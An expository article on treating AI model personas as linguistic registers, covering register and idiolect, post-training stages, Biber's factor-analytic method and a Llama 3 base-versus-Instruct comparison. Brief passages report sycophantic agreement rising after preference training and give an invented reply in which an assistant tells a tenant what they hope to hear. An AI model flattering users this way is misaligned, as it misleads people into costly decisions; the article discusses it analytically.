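# Assistant personas as linguistic registers across model generations

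## What register, idiolect and persona mean

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as conversation, a news report or a business memo. Linguists measure registers by counting grammatical features (pronouns, contractions, relative clauses and dozens more) and finding which ones rise and fall together across texts. In the last few years researchers have applied this method to large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns to write from an enormous body of text, and its developer then trains it further to answer users in the character of a helpful assistant. New versions come out every few months, and users may find a new version warmer, drier or more cautious than the old one. They may get this impression because the assistant writes in a different register, has different habits of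 expression, or does different things for them, regardless of wording.

### Register, genre and style

The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, describe a register in three parts: the situation in which people use it, the linguistic features common in its texts, and the functions that connect the features to the situation. In conversation, for example, two or more people are together, respond to each other, and talk mostly about their own lives or something in view. They often use first- and second-person pronouns and questions because they are talking about themselves and each other and have somebody to ask. A news reporter addresses no particular person and seldom has reason to mention her own feelings, so these features are rare in news reports.

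These are differences of degree. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, and very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. An analyst therefore has to count across many texts before making claims about a register. A register can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of medical research articles, so the answers of a chat assistant could also make up a register. In their situation, one person types a request, the assistant replies in writing, the two share no surroundings, and the purpose is mostly to inform or to get a task done.

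Biber (2012) argues that registers differ in vocabulary, in grammar and in how particular words combine with particular constructions. He warns that an average over several registers includes traits that some of them lack and leaves out patterns that matter in others. Comparing two assistants carries the same risk if one has been answering mathematics problems and the other writing wedding speeches.

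Biber and Conrad treat genre and style as more specialized notions. Genre concerns the conventions used to construct a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes. A genre feature may occur only once in a text, and convention usually explains it better than communicative need does. An assistant's habit of closing with an offer of further help would be a genre feature. Style, like register, concerns the words and constructions that occur throughout a text, but in style these reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period rather than the demands of the situation.

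### Idiolect

An idiolect is the language of one speaker. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, quote the Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition, "the habits of expression of a single person". On their account, an idiolect emerges from a person's history with the language rather than by choice, and stays relatively stable across topics and contexts. They propose extending the term to language models, arguing that a model's habits are consistent, specific to that model and visible at several levels of language.

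They contrast idiolect with style, meaning deliberate choices of formality or tone that a writer can adopt or drop. This is close to what Biber and Conrad call register. Biber and Conrad use "style" for something closer to idiolect, linked to particular authors. In *Neurobiber*, a program that tags texts for register features, Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use "style" more loosely, for variation at any level from the individual to the group. "Register" and "idiolect" are safer terms because "style" has so many meanings.

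Register varies with the situation, while idiolect stays with the speaker. Separating them requires samples of the same people writing or speaking in several situations. In *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, Gracheva (2023) analyzed the language of 112 speakers aged 19 to 23 in seven registers, including interviews, emails, text messages and essays. She found four dimensions, or groups of features that rise and fall together. On one, contractions, present-tense verbs and demonstrative pronouns become more common as long words and strings of nouns become less common. Register accounted for 76 to 79 percent of the variation on three dimensions and 38 percent on the fourth, while the speaker's identity accounted for at most 1 percent.

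That result is weaker evidence against idiolects than it may seem, because Gracheva's four dimensions captured only 21 percent of the variation in the features she counted. Her method keeps only the variation that features share, so it would mostly leave out one person's fondness for a particular connective. Her figures do show that a speaker's place on the shared dimensions depends overwhelmingly on what the speaker is doing. *Register versus idiolect variation* (2018), a study of texts that Czech writers produced for set scenarios, found a smaller difference in the same direction. It placed every text in a space of such dimensions, where two texts by one author were 1.46 units apart on average and two texts for the same scenario were 1.10 units apart.

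*Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis* (Grieve, 2023) makes the boundary between register and idiolect harder to draw. Grieve analysed 130 opinion columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, two British conservatives of similar age and education who wrote for the same newspaper. One analysis used the frequencies of common function words, the usual way of settling disputed authorship, and the other used register features. Both distinguished the two writers, and their scores for individual columns correlated at 0.90, ignoring sign. The register analysis also explained why the columns could be told apart. Moore tends to argue by telling stories, with past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while Hague tends to argue by exposition, with abstract nouns and the phrases that modify them.

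Grieve concludes that authors are recognizable because each writes in a slightly different register. Two columnists are a narrow basis for so general a claim, and he calls for more research himself. Moore used *which* as a relative pronoun 66 times and Hague 9 times. Storytelling does not explain this difference, and Grieve suspects it is one of dialect. Some apparent personal habits are thus preferences for one register over another, while others have no known purpose. A list of features on which two writers differ is not enough to tell these apart. An analyst also has to know whether the features vary together and whether they persist when the situation changes.

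### From base model to Assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. According to Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, it can play many characters by predicting what each might say. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant by teaching it to play one character in particular, the helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant". A model's persona is the character it presents in its outputs, and the Assistant is the default persona of a chat product. When people say a model's character has changed, they mean that the traits they perceive in this persona have changed. Lu and colleagues distinguish constructing a persona from stabilizing it, and they conclude from measurements inside three models that post-training ties a model to the Assistant only loosely.

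Post-training usually runs in stages, and each affects the model's writing differently. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect pairs of prompts and responses and train the model to predict the responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the aim as following instructions and answering in the desired format and style. Because the model learns by imitating the example responses, it can pick up any regular pattern in them, including their register and their writers' habits.

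Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on triplets of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a separate reward model that learns to score answers from people's rankings. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO doesn't need this reward model. A preference pair has no label for which difference between the two answers led to the preference, so if the preferred answers tend to be both more accurate and more formal, the model can learn both traits.

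The last stage in many training recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model learns from answers it writes itself. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as using a deterministic rule-based verifier in place of a learned reward model. Commonly, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers with higher rewards than others in the group. When the rule checks only the solution to a mathematics problem, it puts no direct pressure on the wording around the solution.

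Training recipes differ between developers. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes training with SFT and an online form of DPO, in which the model produces two candidate answers and a reward model ranks them. During SFT, the model is also trained to match the output probabilities of a larger model, Mistral Medium 3. Habits that seem to be a model's own may therefore have come from the larger model it was trained to match.

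The boundary between base model and assistant is also blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training for the Allen Institute for AI's open models: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion, and a shorter stage for long documents. The midtraining data include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so comparing it with its post-trained version will understate how much such text affects a model's writing.

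Olmo 3 also shows that a single training stage, DPO, can affect both how a model writes and what it does. For the Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the answers in the DPO data to encourage concise replies, and the replies stayed short through RLVR. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which means siding with users whether or not they are right, more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through RLVR. In part of the DPO data, a large model had written the preferred answer in each pair and a very small one the rejected answer. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs that another model had judged. Knowing which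 stage a model went through is therefore not enough to tell whether its writing or its behavior changed.

### Three explanations of a changed character

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as sycophancy, refusing requests or planning before answering. The definition doesn't depend on wording, so a model that turns down a request is refusing whether it writes in the language of a contract or of a text message.

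If a new version of an assistant seems friendlier than the last because it has moved to another register, its linguistic features should have changed together, in a pattern that already separates human registers. More contractions should come with more pronouns, more present-tense verbs and fewer strings of nouns, as they do among Gracheva's speakers. A rise in contractions alone would count against this explanation, as would a combination of features that no human situation calls for.

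If the new version has acquired different habits, the differences should persist across situations, in a recipe as much as in a summary of a contract. They need not form a coherent style or serve any purpose. A favourite adverb was probably part of a register if it disappears when a user asks for a business memo, but it is more likely to be idiolect if it appears in the memo, the recipe and a condolence letter.

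If the change lies in disposition, the behaviour should differ even when an experimenter holds the wording constant. The experimenter can test this by scoring only the act (whether the model agreed, refused or asked for more information) or by comparing replies that match in length and tone. Counts of grammatical features are a poor guide to behaviour, since either can change greatly while the other stays the same.

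All three explanations can be true together. A single round of training could make an assistant more conversational, give it a pet phrase and make it more likely to agree. Register and idiolect can also overlap in the same features. If a model wrote everything, including legal summaries, like a friendly conversation, its features would match a human register but persist across situations as an idiolect does. People seldom do this, to judge by the 1 percent that Gracheva's speakers contributed as individuals. Researchers therefore need to measure how far models adapt to the situation before they attribute a difference between versions to register or idiolect.

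The answer also affects how we understand post-training. A shift of register would suggest that post-training mostly selects a way of writing that the base model had already learned from human texts, whereas new habits that don't correspond to any situation in which people write would suggest that it adds something. A new disposition could appear alongside either change or without them.

### An invented example: the tenant's deposit

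An invented example shows the three kinds of difference one at a time. A tenant writes that the landlord has kept the whole deposit without giving reasons. The flat was spotless, the tenant adds, apart from a burn on the kitchen worktop, so surely he can't keep any of the money. An assistant replies:

> He's probably right to keep some of it. You could ask him in writing for a list of what he's taken off and why, and give him two weeks to answer. If he doesn't, you can take him to the small claims court.

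A second reply differs from it only in register:

> Some deduction is probably fair. The first step is to ask the landlord in writing for a list of deductions and the reasons for them, to be provided within two weeks. If the landlord doesn't reply, the next option is to file a claim in small claims court.

Both replies give the same advice in the same order, but the first has nine personal pronouns and three contractions, and the second has none. The second reply uses nouns (*request*, *deductions*, *response*) in place of the first reply's verbs (*ask*, *taken off*, *answer*) and links them with prepositions. It also uses one noun to modify another in *response deadline*. These changes go together because they turn talk addressed to a person into a written notice for anyone in that position.

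The next reply pairs with the first one again and differs from it only in idiolect:

> He's probably right to keep some of it. You could ask him in writing for a breakdown of what he's taken off and why, and give him fourteen days to reply. If he doesn't, you can take him to the small claims court.

The pronouns and contractions are unchanged, but *likely* has replaced *probably*, *breakdown* has replaced *list*, *fourteen days* has replaced *two weeks*, *reply* has replaced *answer*, and there is a new dash. None of these changes makes the text more or less suitable for the tenant, and the dash and *breakdown* serve no common purpose. We cannot tell from a single reply whether these are habits. They become evidence of an idiolect if the same assistant also writes *likely* and uses dashes when asked for a bread recipe or a cover letter.

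Finally, a reply that differs from the first only in disposition:

> He's probably wrong to keep any of it. Ask him for a list of what he's taken off and why. Put it in writing and give him two weeks. If he doesn't answer, you can take him to the small claims court.

Two words have changed, *right* to *wrong* and *some* to *any*. The burn on the worktop is still there, but this assistant has told the tenant what they hoped to hear. A real change of disposition usually changes more of the language, since a model that contradicts its users more often will probably also write more concessions and hedges. Here, though, a program that counts pronouns, contractions and verb forms would give both replies the same profile, even though a tenant who trusted the last one might go to court over money the landlord was entitled to keep.

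## How factor analysis finds dimensions of register

To compare dozens of linguistic features, such as pronouns and contractions, across hundreds of texts, an analyst needs a method for finding which features rise and fall together. Biber introduced one, multidimensional analysis (MDA), in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). MDA uses factor analysis, a statistical technique that explains the correlations among many measurements by a few underlying variables, called factors.

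### Counting the features

The analyst first needs texts from many registers, because a feature that is equally common everywhere can't correlate with anything. Biber's 1988 study drew on the LOB Corpus (about 500 written texts in 15 genres), the London-Lund Corpus (87 spoken texts), and some personal and professional letters, according to the University of Bamberg's teaching page *Dimensions of English*.

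He then chose 67 features that earlier research had linked to a communicative function, without deciding in advance which would matter. Reymann (2002), in *The Textual Dimension Involved-Informational*, quotes his aim of including "the widest possible range of potentially important linguistic features". The list covers tenses, pronouns, kinds of subordinate clause and classes of verb, such as the "private" verbs for mental states (*think*, *feel*). A program tags each word with its part of speech, then searches for the pattern that defines each feature.

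Longer texts usually contain more of each feature, so the analyst converts counts to rates per 1,000 words. For example, six contractions in a 300-word reply is a rate of 20. Average word length and the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) are measured on their own scales.

The result is a table with one row for each text and one column for each feature. Berber Sardinha (2025), in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, follows Biber in using texts as the rows, because a study of individual verbs or clauses can't show which features occur in the same texts, and one total for each corpus leaves too few observations for statistical inference.

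### From correlations to factors

Next the analyst computes the correlation between every two features, which for 67 features means 2,211 pairs. The common factor model describes these correlations as

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Here R is the correlation matrix, with 67 rows and 67 columns. Λ (lambda) is the matrix of loadings, with a row for each feature and a column for each factor, and a loading is a number for how strongly a feature goes with a factor. Λᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Ψ (psi) has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which holds each feature's unique variance, the part that no factor explains. Since Ψ contributes nothing off the diagonal, the factors alone must account for the correlation between any two different features i and j. With k factors,

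rᵢⱼ ≈ λᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + λᵢ₂λⱼ₂ + … + λᵢₖλⱼₖ

Suppose there is only one factor, and contractions load .8 on it, second-person pronouns .7 and nouns −.6. The model then predicts a correlation of .56 between contractions and second-person pronouns, and of −.48 between contractions and nouns. The factor explains .8² = .64 of the variance in contractions (their communality), and the remaining .36 is their uniqueness. SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines the residual correlation as the difference between the predicted and actual correlations. Small residuals mean the factors fit the data well.

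Principal component analysis is similar to factor analysis but has no Ψ. According to the Personality Project, an online resource on psychological measurement, a component is a weighted sum of the observed features, while the factor model treats each observed feature as a weighted sum of unobserved factors. Components therefore include some of the variation unique to a single feature, which factor analysis separates out in Ψ.

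The analyst has to choose how many factors to keep, because the mathematics doesn't determine the number. The documentation for pybiber, a Python package for MDA, includes an example with 170 student papers from 17 disciplines. The program first drops features that correlate at .20 or less with every other feature, in this case gerunds and one kind of relative clause. It then computes eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each successive factor could account for. Analysts conventionally keep factors with eigenvalues above 1 and look for the point where the values level off. The eigenvalues in the example are 9.7, 4.5, 3.0, 2.5 and so on down to 1.8 for the tenth factor, so the first rule alone would keep at least ten factors, but the example uses three.

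The data also do not determine a unique set of loadings, which *Factor Models in Statistics* calls the "rotation problem." An analyst can rotate the factors, like the axes of a map, and get different loadings that reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts choose a rotation that makes the factors easy to interpret, ideally with each feature loading heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others. The promax rotation in pybiber also lets the factors correlate with each other. The model then becomes R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, where Φ (phi) holds the correlations among the factors.

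Finally, the analyst disregards small loadings, usually those between −.35 and .35, and asks what the remaining features have in common. On Biber's first factor, private verbs load .96, contractions .90 and second-person pronouns .86, while nouns load −.80 and prepositions −.54. People use the first group when they talk to someone about thoughts and feelings and have no time to edit. Writers use the second group to pack information into a text they can revise. Biber named the dimension "involved versus informational production". Telephone and face-to-face conversations score around 35 on it, and official documents score below −15.

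The six dimensions of 1988 are as follows, with features from the University of Bamberg's copy of the loadings.

| Dimension | Features at the positive pole | Features at the negative pole | Registers near the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved vs. informational production | Private verbs, contractions, present tense, second-person pronouns | Nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, adjectives before nouns | Telephone conversations; official documents |
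| 2. Narrative vs. non-narrative concerns | Past tense, third-person pronouns, perfect aspect, verbs of saying | None of its own | Romance fiction; broadcasts |
| 3. Explicit vs. situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with *who* or *which*, nominalizations (*refusal*), phrases joined by *and* | Adverbials of time and place, other adverbs | Official documents; broadcasts |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, *will* and *must*, verbs of urging, *if* clauses | None | Professional letters; broadcasts |
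| 5. Abstract vs. non-abstract information | Passives, connectives such as *therefore*, past participial clauses | None of its own | Academic prose; telephone conversations |
| 6. On-line informational elaboration | *That* clauses after verbs and adjectives, demonstratives | None of its own | Speeches score high |

"None of its own" means that any features at that end load more strongly on another factor. A low score on Dimension 4 means only that a text has few of the listed features. Biber also extracted a seventh factor, with *seem*, *appear* and a few hedges, but later studies have often left it out because so few features load on it.

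### Scoring a text

A dimension score places one text on a dimension. The analyst first standardizes each rate by subtracting the feature's mean in the reference corpus and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely texts differ on it:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here xⱼ is the rate of feature j in the text, μⱼ its mean and σⱼ its standard deviation. The score is the sum of the standardized rates of the positive features minus the sum for the negative features:

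D = Σ zⱼ (positive features) − Σ zⱼ (negative features)

The loadings determine which features count toward the sum and with which sign, but every feature that counts has equal weight, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* explains. On Dimension 1, 23 positive and 5 negative features load more strongly than on any other factor. *Wh*- clauses (*what he wanted*) have a loading of .47 and private verbs have one of .96, but both change the score by the same amount if their rates are equally far from their means in standard deviations.

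The alternative is to estimate factor scores, with weights that depend on the loadings. Psychologists still dispute which is better. Widaman and Revelle (2024), for example, wrote *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time* in reply to a colleague who championed estimated scores. For comparing model versions, the plain sum has the advantage of being easier to trace back to the counts.

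The table below scores two versions of an assistant on eight of the 28 features. All the figures are invented, but a real study would take the means and standard deviations from Biber's corpus. Rates are per 1,000 words.

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Version A: rate | Version A: z | Version B: rate | Version B: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 15 | 20 | 25 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
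| Second-person pronouns (+) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 2.0 | 15 | 0.5 |
| First-person pronouns (+) | 25 | 25 | 10 | −0.6 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Private verbs (+) | 20 | 10 | 18 | −0.2 | 8 | −1.2 |
| Present tense (+) | 80 | 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 |
| Nouns (−) | 180 | 40 | 200 | 0.5 | 260 | 2.0 |
| Prepositions (−) | 110 | 25 | 100 | −0.4 | 120 | 0.4 |
| Adjectives before nouns (−) | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0.0 | 90 | 1.5 |

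For version A, the positive features add up to 2.2 and the negative ones to 0.1, so D = 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1. For version B, the sums are −2.7 and 3.9, so D = −2.7 − 3.9 = −6.6. Version B is more informational by 8.7 points. Neither score is comparable to the 35 for a telephone conversation, because 20 features are missing.

Version A's score depends almost entirely on the word *you*. It uses first-person pronouns and private verbs less than the average text, although in human conversation these rise along with *you*. A third version that used 57 contractions per 1,000 words and every other feature at its average rate would also score exactly 2.1, even though it would have no conversational register.

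### Old dimensions or new ones

An analyst can score new texts on Biber's dimensions, as above, or run a new factor analysis on them. The chapter *testing short text multi dimensional analysis* describes these as separate approaches to MDA. Scoring requires only the feature rates of the new texts and the 1988 means and standard deviations, and the fixed scale makes results from different models comparable. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models* (2026) uses scoring. In its conversation data, every model tested scored as less involved than the human speakers, and in academic writing all but one scored as more narrative than the human authors.

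Interpreting these scores assumes that the features in each sum still occur together. In Biber's corpus they do, because people use them in the same situations. Somebody chatting with a friend, for example, uses contractions and also says *I think*. If post-training has raised a model's rate of contractions without changing the rest, the sum mixes features that no longer measure the same thing, and "more involved" is a poor description of the text. Berber Sardinha proposes the term "register metamorphosis" for texts that look like one register on the surface but have the grammar of another, such as an AI-written conversation that resembles an interview or a list of frequently asked questions. Such a text could receive an unremarkable score near the middle of Dimension 1.

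A new factor analysis can reveal combinations of features that the old dimensions miss. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, analysed 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries by people, and 100 texts on the same topics by the 2023 model ChatGPT-3.5. They kept the 20 features that occurred at least five times per 1,000 words and extracted three factors, which explained about half the variance. The first factor contrasted dense with less dense information and the third involved narration, so both have counterparts in Biber's work.

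On the second factor, adverbs (.59) and passives (.54) opposed nominalizations (−.88) and phrases joined by *and* (−.68). This factor separated all the human texts from all the ChatGPT texts, and Dentella and colleagues regard it as a pattern that earlier MDA research had seldom found. Part of the pattern has a precedent, since adverbs also oppose nominalizations and joined phrases on Biber's third factor. The opposition between passives and nominalizations is the unusual part. Human academic prose and official documents score high on both explicit reference and abstract information, so they tend to have both features, whereas ChatGPT used many nominalizations and few passives.

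The study pooled human and model texts, so its second factor doesn't show that these features vary together within ChatGPT's writing. If ChatGPT uses more nominalizations and fewer adverbs than people do, the two features will correlate negatively in the pooled data even if they are unrelated within each group. The factor may then be little more than the average difference between ChatGPT's writing and people's.

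To test whether human dimensions hold for model text, an analyst has to factor the two sets separately. Berber Sardinha recommends this, with the same procedure for both and the same registers in each. His example compares 500 texts from textbooks for learners of English with AI-generated texts in the same registers and numbers. The analyst then rotates the model's factors as close as possible to the human ones, since otherwise an arbitrary choice of axes could make them look different, and compares the loadings. A common measure is the congruence coefficient, which for loadings λⱼ in human text and λ′ⱼ in model text is

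φ = Σ λⱼλ′ⱼ / √(Σ λⱼ² · Σ λ′ⱼ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, equals 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose contractions, second-person pronouns and nouns load .9, .8 and −.8 in human text, but .1, .8 and −.7 in model text. Then φ = 1.29 / √(2.09 × 1.14), or about .84. That is fairly high, even though contractions barely load on the dimension in model text, so the analyst should also inspect the individual loadings. Analysts can also hold the human loadings fixed, use them to predict the correlations in the model's texts, and look for large residuals.

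Any such comparison needs a human baseline. Alkiek and colleagues ran a component analysis on CORE, a corpus whose registers range from discussion forums to encyclopedia articles. Their second component resembled Biber's Dimension 1. The first grouped short stories, speeches and interviews with opinion pieces, and so mixed narration with personal stance. If a different corpus and technique change the dimensions this much, a partial mismatch in a model's texts isn't evidence that the model is unusual. Comparing two random halves of the human corpus would show how much agreement to expect.

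A model that writes similarly whatever the task also complicates the test, since features that barely vary can't correlate strongly. Dentella and colleagues found far less variation among ChatGPT's scores than among human scores on their narrative factor. The prompts must therefore elicit a wide range of registers before weak loadings can count as evidence that features no longer vary together. The units of analysis must also remain texts, because using whole models as units would show which traits go together across models, which is a different question.

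### Current tools

Biber's own tagger has never been available to the wider research community, according to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, which presents a newer tagger. But Biber published his algorithms, and Nini used them to rebuild the 1988 version as the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT). MAT uses the Stanford Tagger to label parts of speech, then places a text on the 1988 dimensions and finds the closest of the text types Biber later defined. Lancaster University offers a tool that accepts MAT's counts and either scores them on Biber's dimensions or runs a full new analysis.

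Packages for R and Python can handle larger jobs. In R, pseudobibeR counts the 67 features, and *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare student papers with other texts. Its companion package, mda.biber, runs the factor analysis and measures how much of the variation in each dimension comes from differences between groups of texts, as described in CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package*. In Python, pybiber counts the features and runs the factor analysis, and it can also score texts on the 1988 dimensions.

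BiberPlus, the Python library by Alkiek and colleagues, extends the set to 96 features. They also trained a neural network, Neurobiber, on BiberPlus's tags to predict which of these features are present in a passage. Neurobiber is about 56 times as fast as MAT. On eight graphics processors, it would take 13.6 days to process a web archive of 1.1 trillion tokens, while eight copies of MAT running in parallel would take 756 days. However, Neurobiber records only whether a feature is present, not how often it occurs. For texts longer than 512 tokens, it marks a feature as present if any stretch contains it, so a long answer will show more features than a short one in the same register. Alkiek and colleagues recommend BiberPlus where exact counts matter.

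They also used Neurobiber's features to judge whether the same person had written both texts in a pair. Most of the texts were fan fiction. The features reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of .77, compared with .78 for a neural network trained for the task and .50 for guessing. Register features therefore also carry information about the individual writer, as they did for Grieve's two columnists.

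### Weaknesses and replies

These results depend on the tagger. Reymann, who rebuilt the features of Dimension 1 for a master's thesis, found some of Biber's definitions vague and others impossible to apply to his tagged texts. His part-of-speech tagger was 96.36 percent accurate on its test data, or wrong about once in 27 words. Using the same tagger for every model reduces the problem, because random errors affect all versions alike.

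Systematic errors are worse. Biber's rule for *be* as a main verb matches a form of *be* directly followed by an article, a preposition, an adjective or one of a few other items. It catches *he is right* but misses *he is probably right*, so a model version that hedges more would seem to use *be* as a main verb less often. Adjectives have a similar problem. *Linguistic Features*, a guide to the MFTE, explains that both the Biber tagger and MAT identify predicative adjectives (*the flat is clean*) first, then look for attributive ones (*a clean flat*) among the rest. A predicative adjective that the rule misses can therefore be counted as attributive, which pushes the text towards the informational pole. The only real remedy is to check a sample of each model's output by hand.

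Chat replies are also often too short for stable rates. Dimension 1, for example, includes *wh*- questions (those that open with a word such as *what* or *how*), and a single one in a 150-word reply makes a rate of 6.7 per 1,000 words. If the reference corpus had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, that rate would add 6.2 points to the Dimension 1 score. An assistant would then look conversational just because it ends its replies with "What would you like to do next?" BiberPlus can instead record whether each feature occurs in successive chunks of, for example, 100 tokens. A feature that appears in two of five chunks gets a value of 0.4 however often it occurs there. This value is steadier but is no longer a frequency. An analyst can also join several replies to similar prompts into one text, which leaves fewer observations.

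Length distorts the type-token ratio in particular, because longer texts repeat more words. The ratio counts negatively on Dimension 1, so a version that differs only in writing longer answers will seem more involved. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* leaves the ratio out for this reason, while pybiber by default averages it over a moving window of fixed length.

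Biber's dimensions also depend on his corpus, which contains no chats with a machine and no web registers. This is less of a problem for comparisons between versions than for claims about how human a model is, because the old dimensions can still show differences between two versions. But an assistant's replies may vary in ways that the texts in his 1988 study did not, and the scores won't capture those differences. For languages other than English, researchers need a separate MDA model for each language. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), for example, ran a new MDA on Czech texts and their AI-generated counterparts.

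The analyst chooses the number of factors, the rotation and the names of the dimensions. Biber tested each name by checking where the registers fell on the dimension. If Dimension 1 concerns involvement, conversations should be at one end and official documents at the other, and they are. Even established names can cause confusion. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) lists situation-dependent reference as the positive pole of Dimension 3, although in Biber's loadings the positive features are the relative clauses that mark explicit reference. Anyone comparing published scores therefore has to check which pole is positive.

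Researchers can easily infer more about a language model than the loadings support. "Involved production" describes people speaking in real time about their own concerns, but a model's reply can have the same grammar without meeting either condition. Dentella and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT favors nouns over verbs because it has no communicative needs and can't judge whether a statement is true. Their factor analysis shows this pattern but can't test the explanation. They also had no base model for comparison, so the pattern could equally have come from post-training.

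Biber's features don't include formatting, which is much of what users notice first about an assistant's replies. pybiber's list of feature categories covers words and grammar, such as tense, adverbials and pronouns, but not headings, bullet points, bold type or emoji. Formatting can still change the dimension scores indirectly. *You'll need photos, the lease and his letter* contains a second-person pronoun and a contraction, but a bulleted list of *photos*, *lease* and *letter* contains only nouns. The list moves the reply towards the informational pole, although the advice and the reader are the same. An analyst can count the formatting separately and report it beside the dimension scores. A new factor analysis that included formatting would show whether bullet points and nouns increase together, but its dimensions would no longer be Biber's 1988 dimensions.

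## Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning

In 2024 Meta released the open language model Llama 3 as both a base model and an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3 Instruct, which was post-trained to answer requests. Anyone can run both versions, so researchers can compare the model's writing before and after post-training. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind using Biber's features in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024). The journal version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025.

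### Continuing a human text

Reinhart and colleagues used two corpora of 12,000 human-written English texts each. The first contains academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech such as podcasts, and film and television scripts. The second comes from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which also includes magazines and web pages. From every text, they took two consecutive passages of roughly 500 words. Each model received the first passage and continued it for about 500 words. The researchers then compared the model's continuation with the author's second passage. Both continue the same text, so differences between the human and model samples can't come from one having more news reports than the other.

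The study compared six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which have no public base versions, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Some replies were refusals or too short to use. The researchers kept a text only if all six models had produced a usable continuation, which removed nearly a third of the first corpus and left 8,290 texts there and 9,615 in the second. Because this filter excluded any text that even one model refused to continue, the study measures how the models write when they comply and leaves out their disposition to refuse.

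The researchers counted 66 of Biber's features and tested each with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test uses the ranks of the differences between paired passages, so a few extreme passages have little influence on the result.

### A denser style after tuning

The tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that a wrestler "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". They also used nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. One sentence from Llama 3 70B Instruct has four (*deforestation*, *destruction*, *pollution* and *consumption*). Llama 3's base models were closer to human rates on both features. The larger Llama 3.1 base model also did best overall in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*.

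GPT-4o was further from human writing than Llama 3 Instruct was. It used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, nominalizations 2.1 times as often and phrases joined by *and* 1.9 times as often. The differences were also large relative to the variation between passages, at 1.38, 1.23 and 0.81 standard deviations. Larger models generally had the same peculiarities as smaller ones.

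Reinhart and colleagues call this an informationally dense, noun-heavy style. It looks partly like a move to another register, because nominalizations and phrases joined by *and* also rise together in human writing, on Biber's third dimension. Agentless passives (*the flat was cleaned*) and past participial clauses (*cleaned in a hurry, the flat still smelled*) don't fit that explanation. They rise together in Biber's corpus, on the fifth dimension, but GPT-4o used the passives at about half the human rate, while the two GPT-4o models used the participial clauses about three times as often as people. Corpus averages can't show how features vary from text to text, but a model that had simply adopted a register rich in past participial clauses should also have used more passives. The tuned models also kept their dense style when continuing informal speech, which points towards idiolect.

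### What the tuned models share

The table below gives the rates of some less common features as percentages of the human rate. Each range covers a larger and a smaller model. People use most of these features less than once per 1,000 words. But each corpus has more than 4 million words of human text, so even a rate of 0.3 per 1,000 means over a thousand occurrences.

| Feature | GPT-4o models | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 base |
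|---|---|---|---|
| Past participial clauses | 273–307% | 150–158% | 59–71% |
| Hedges (*almost*, *something like*) | 50–63% | 62–67% | 89–92% |
| Omitted *that* (*I think he left*) | 66–75% | 73–75% | 134–151% |
| Discourse particles (*well*, *anyway*) | 60% | 89–91% | 140–146% |
| Split infinitives | 79–94% | 104–110% | 44–49% |
| Relative clauses such as *the way in which* | 56–59% | 38–43% | 50–54% |

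All four tuned models hedge less than people and leave out *that* less often. They also use more past participial clauses than people do, while Llama's base models use fewer. Post-training therefore seems to have moved Llama toward GPT-4o on these features. It brought Llama closer to human writing on two other features. The base models use more discourse particles and fewer split infinitives than people do, and the Instruct models are near the human rate on both. Relative clauses such as *the way in which* are rarer in all six models than in human writing, so tuning can't be the only cause.

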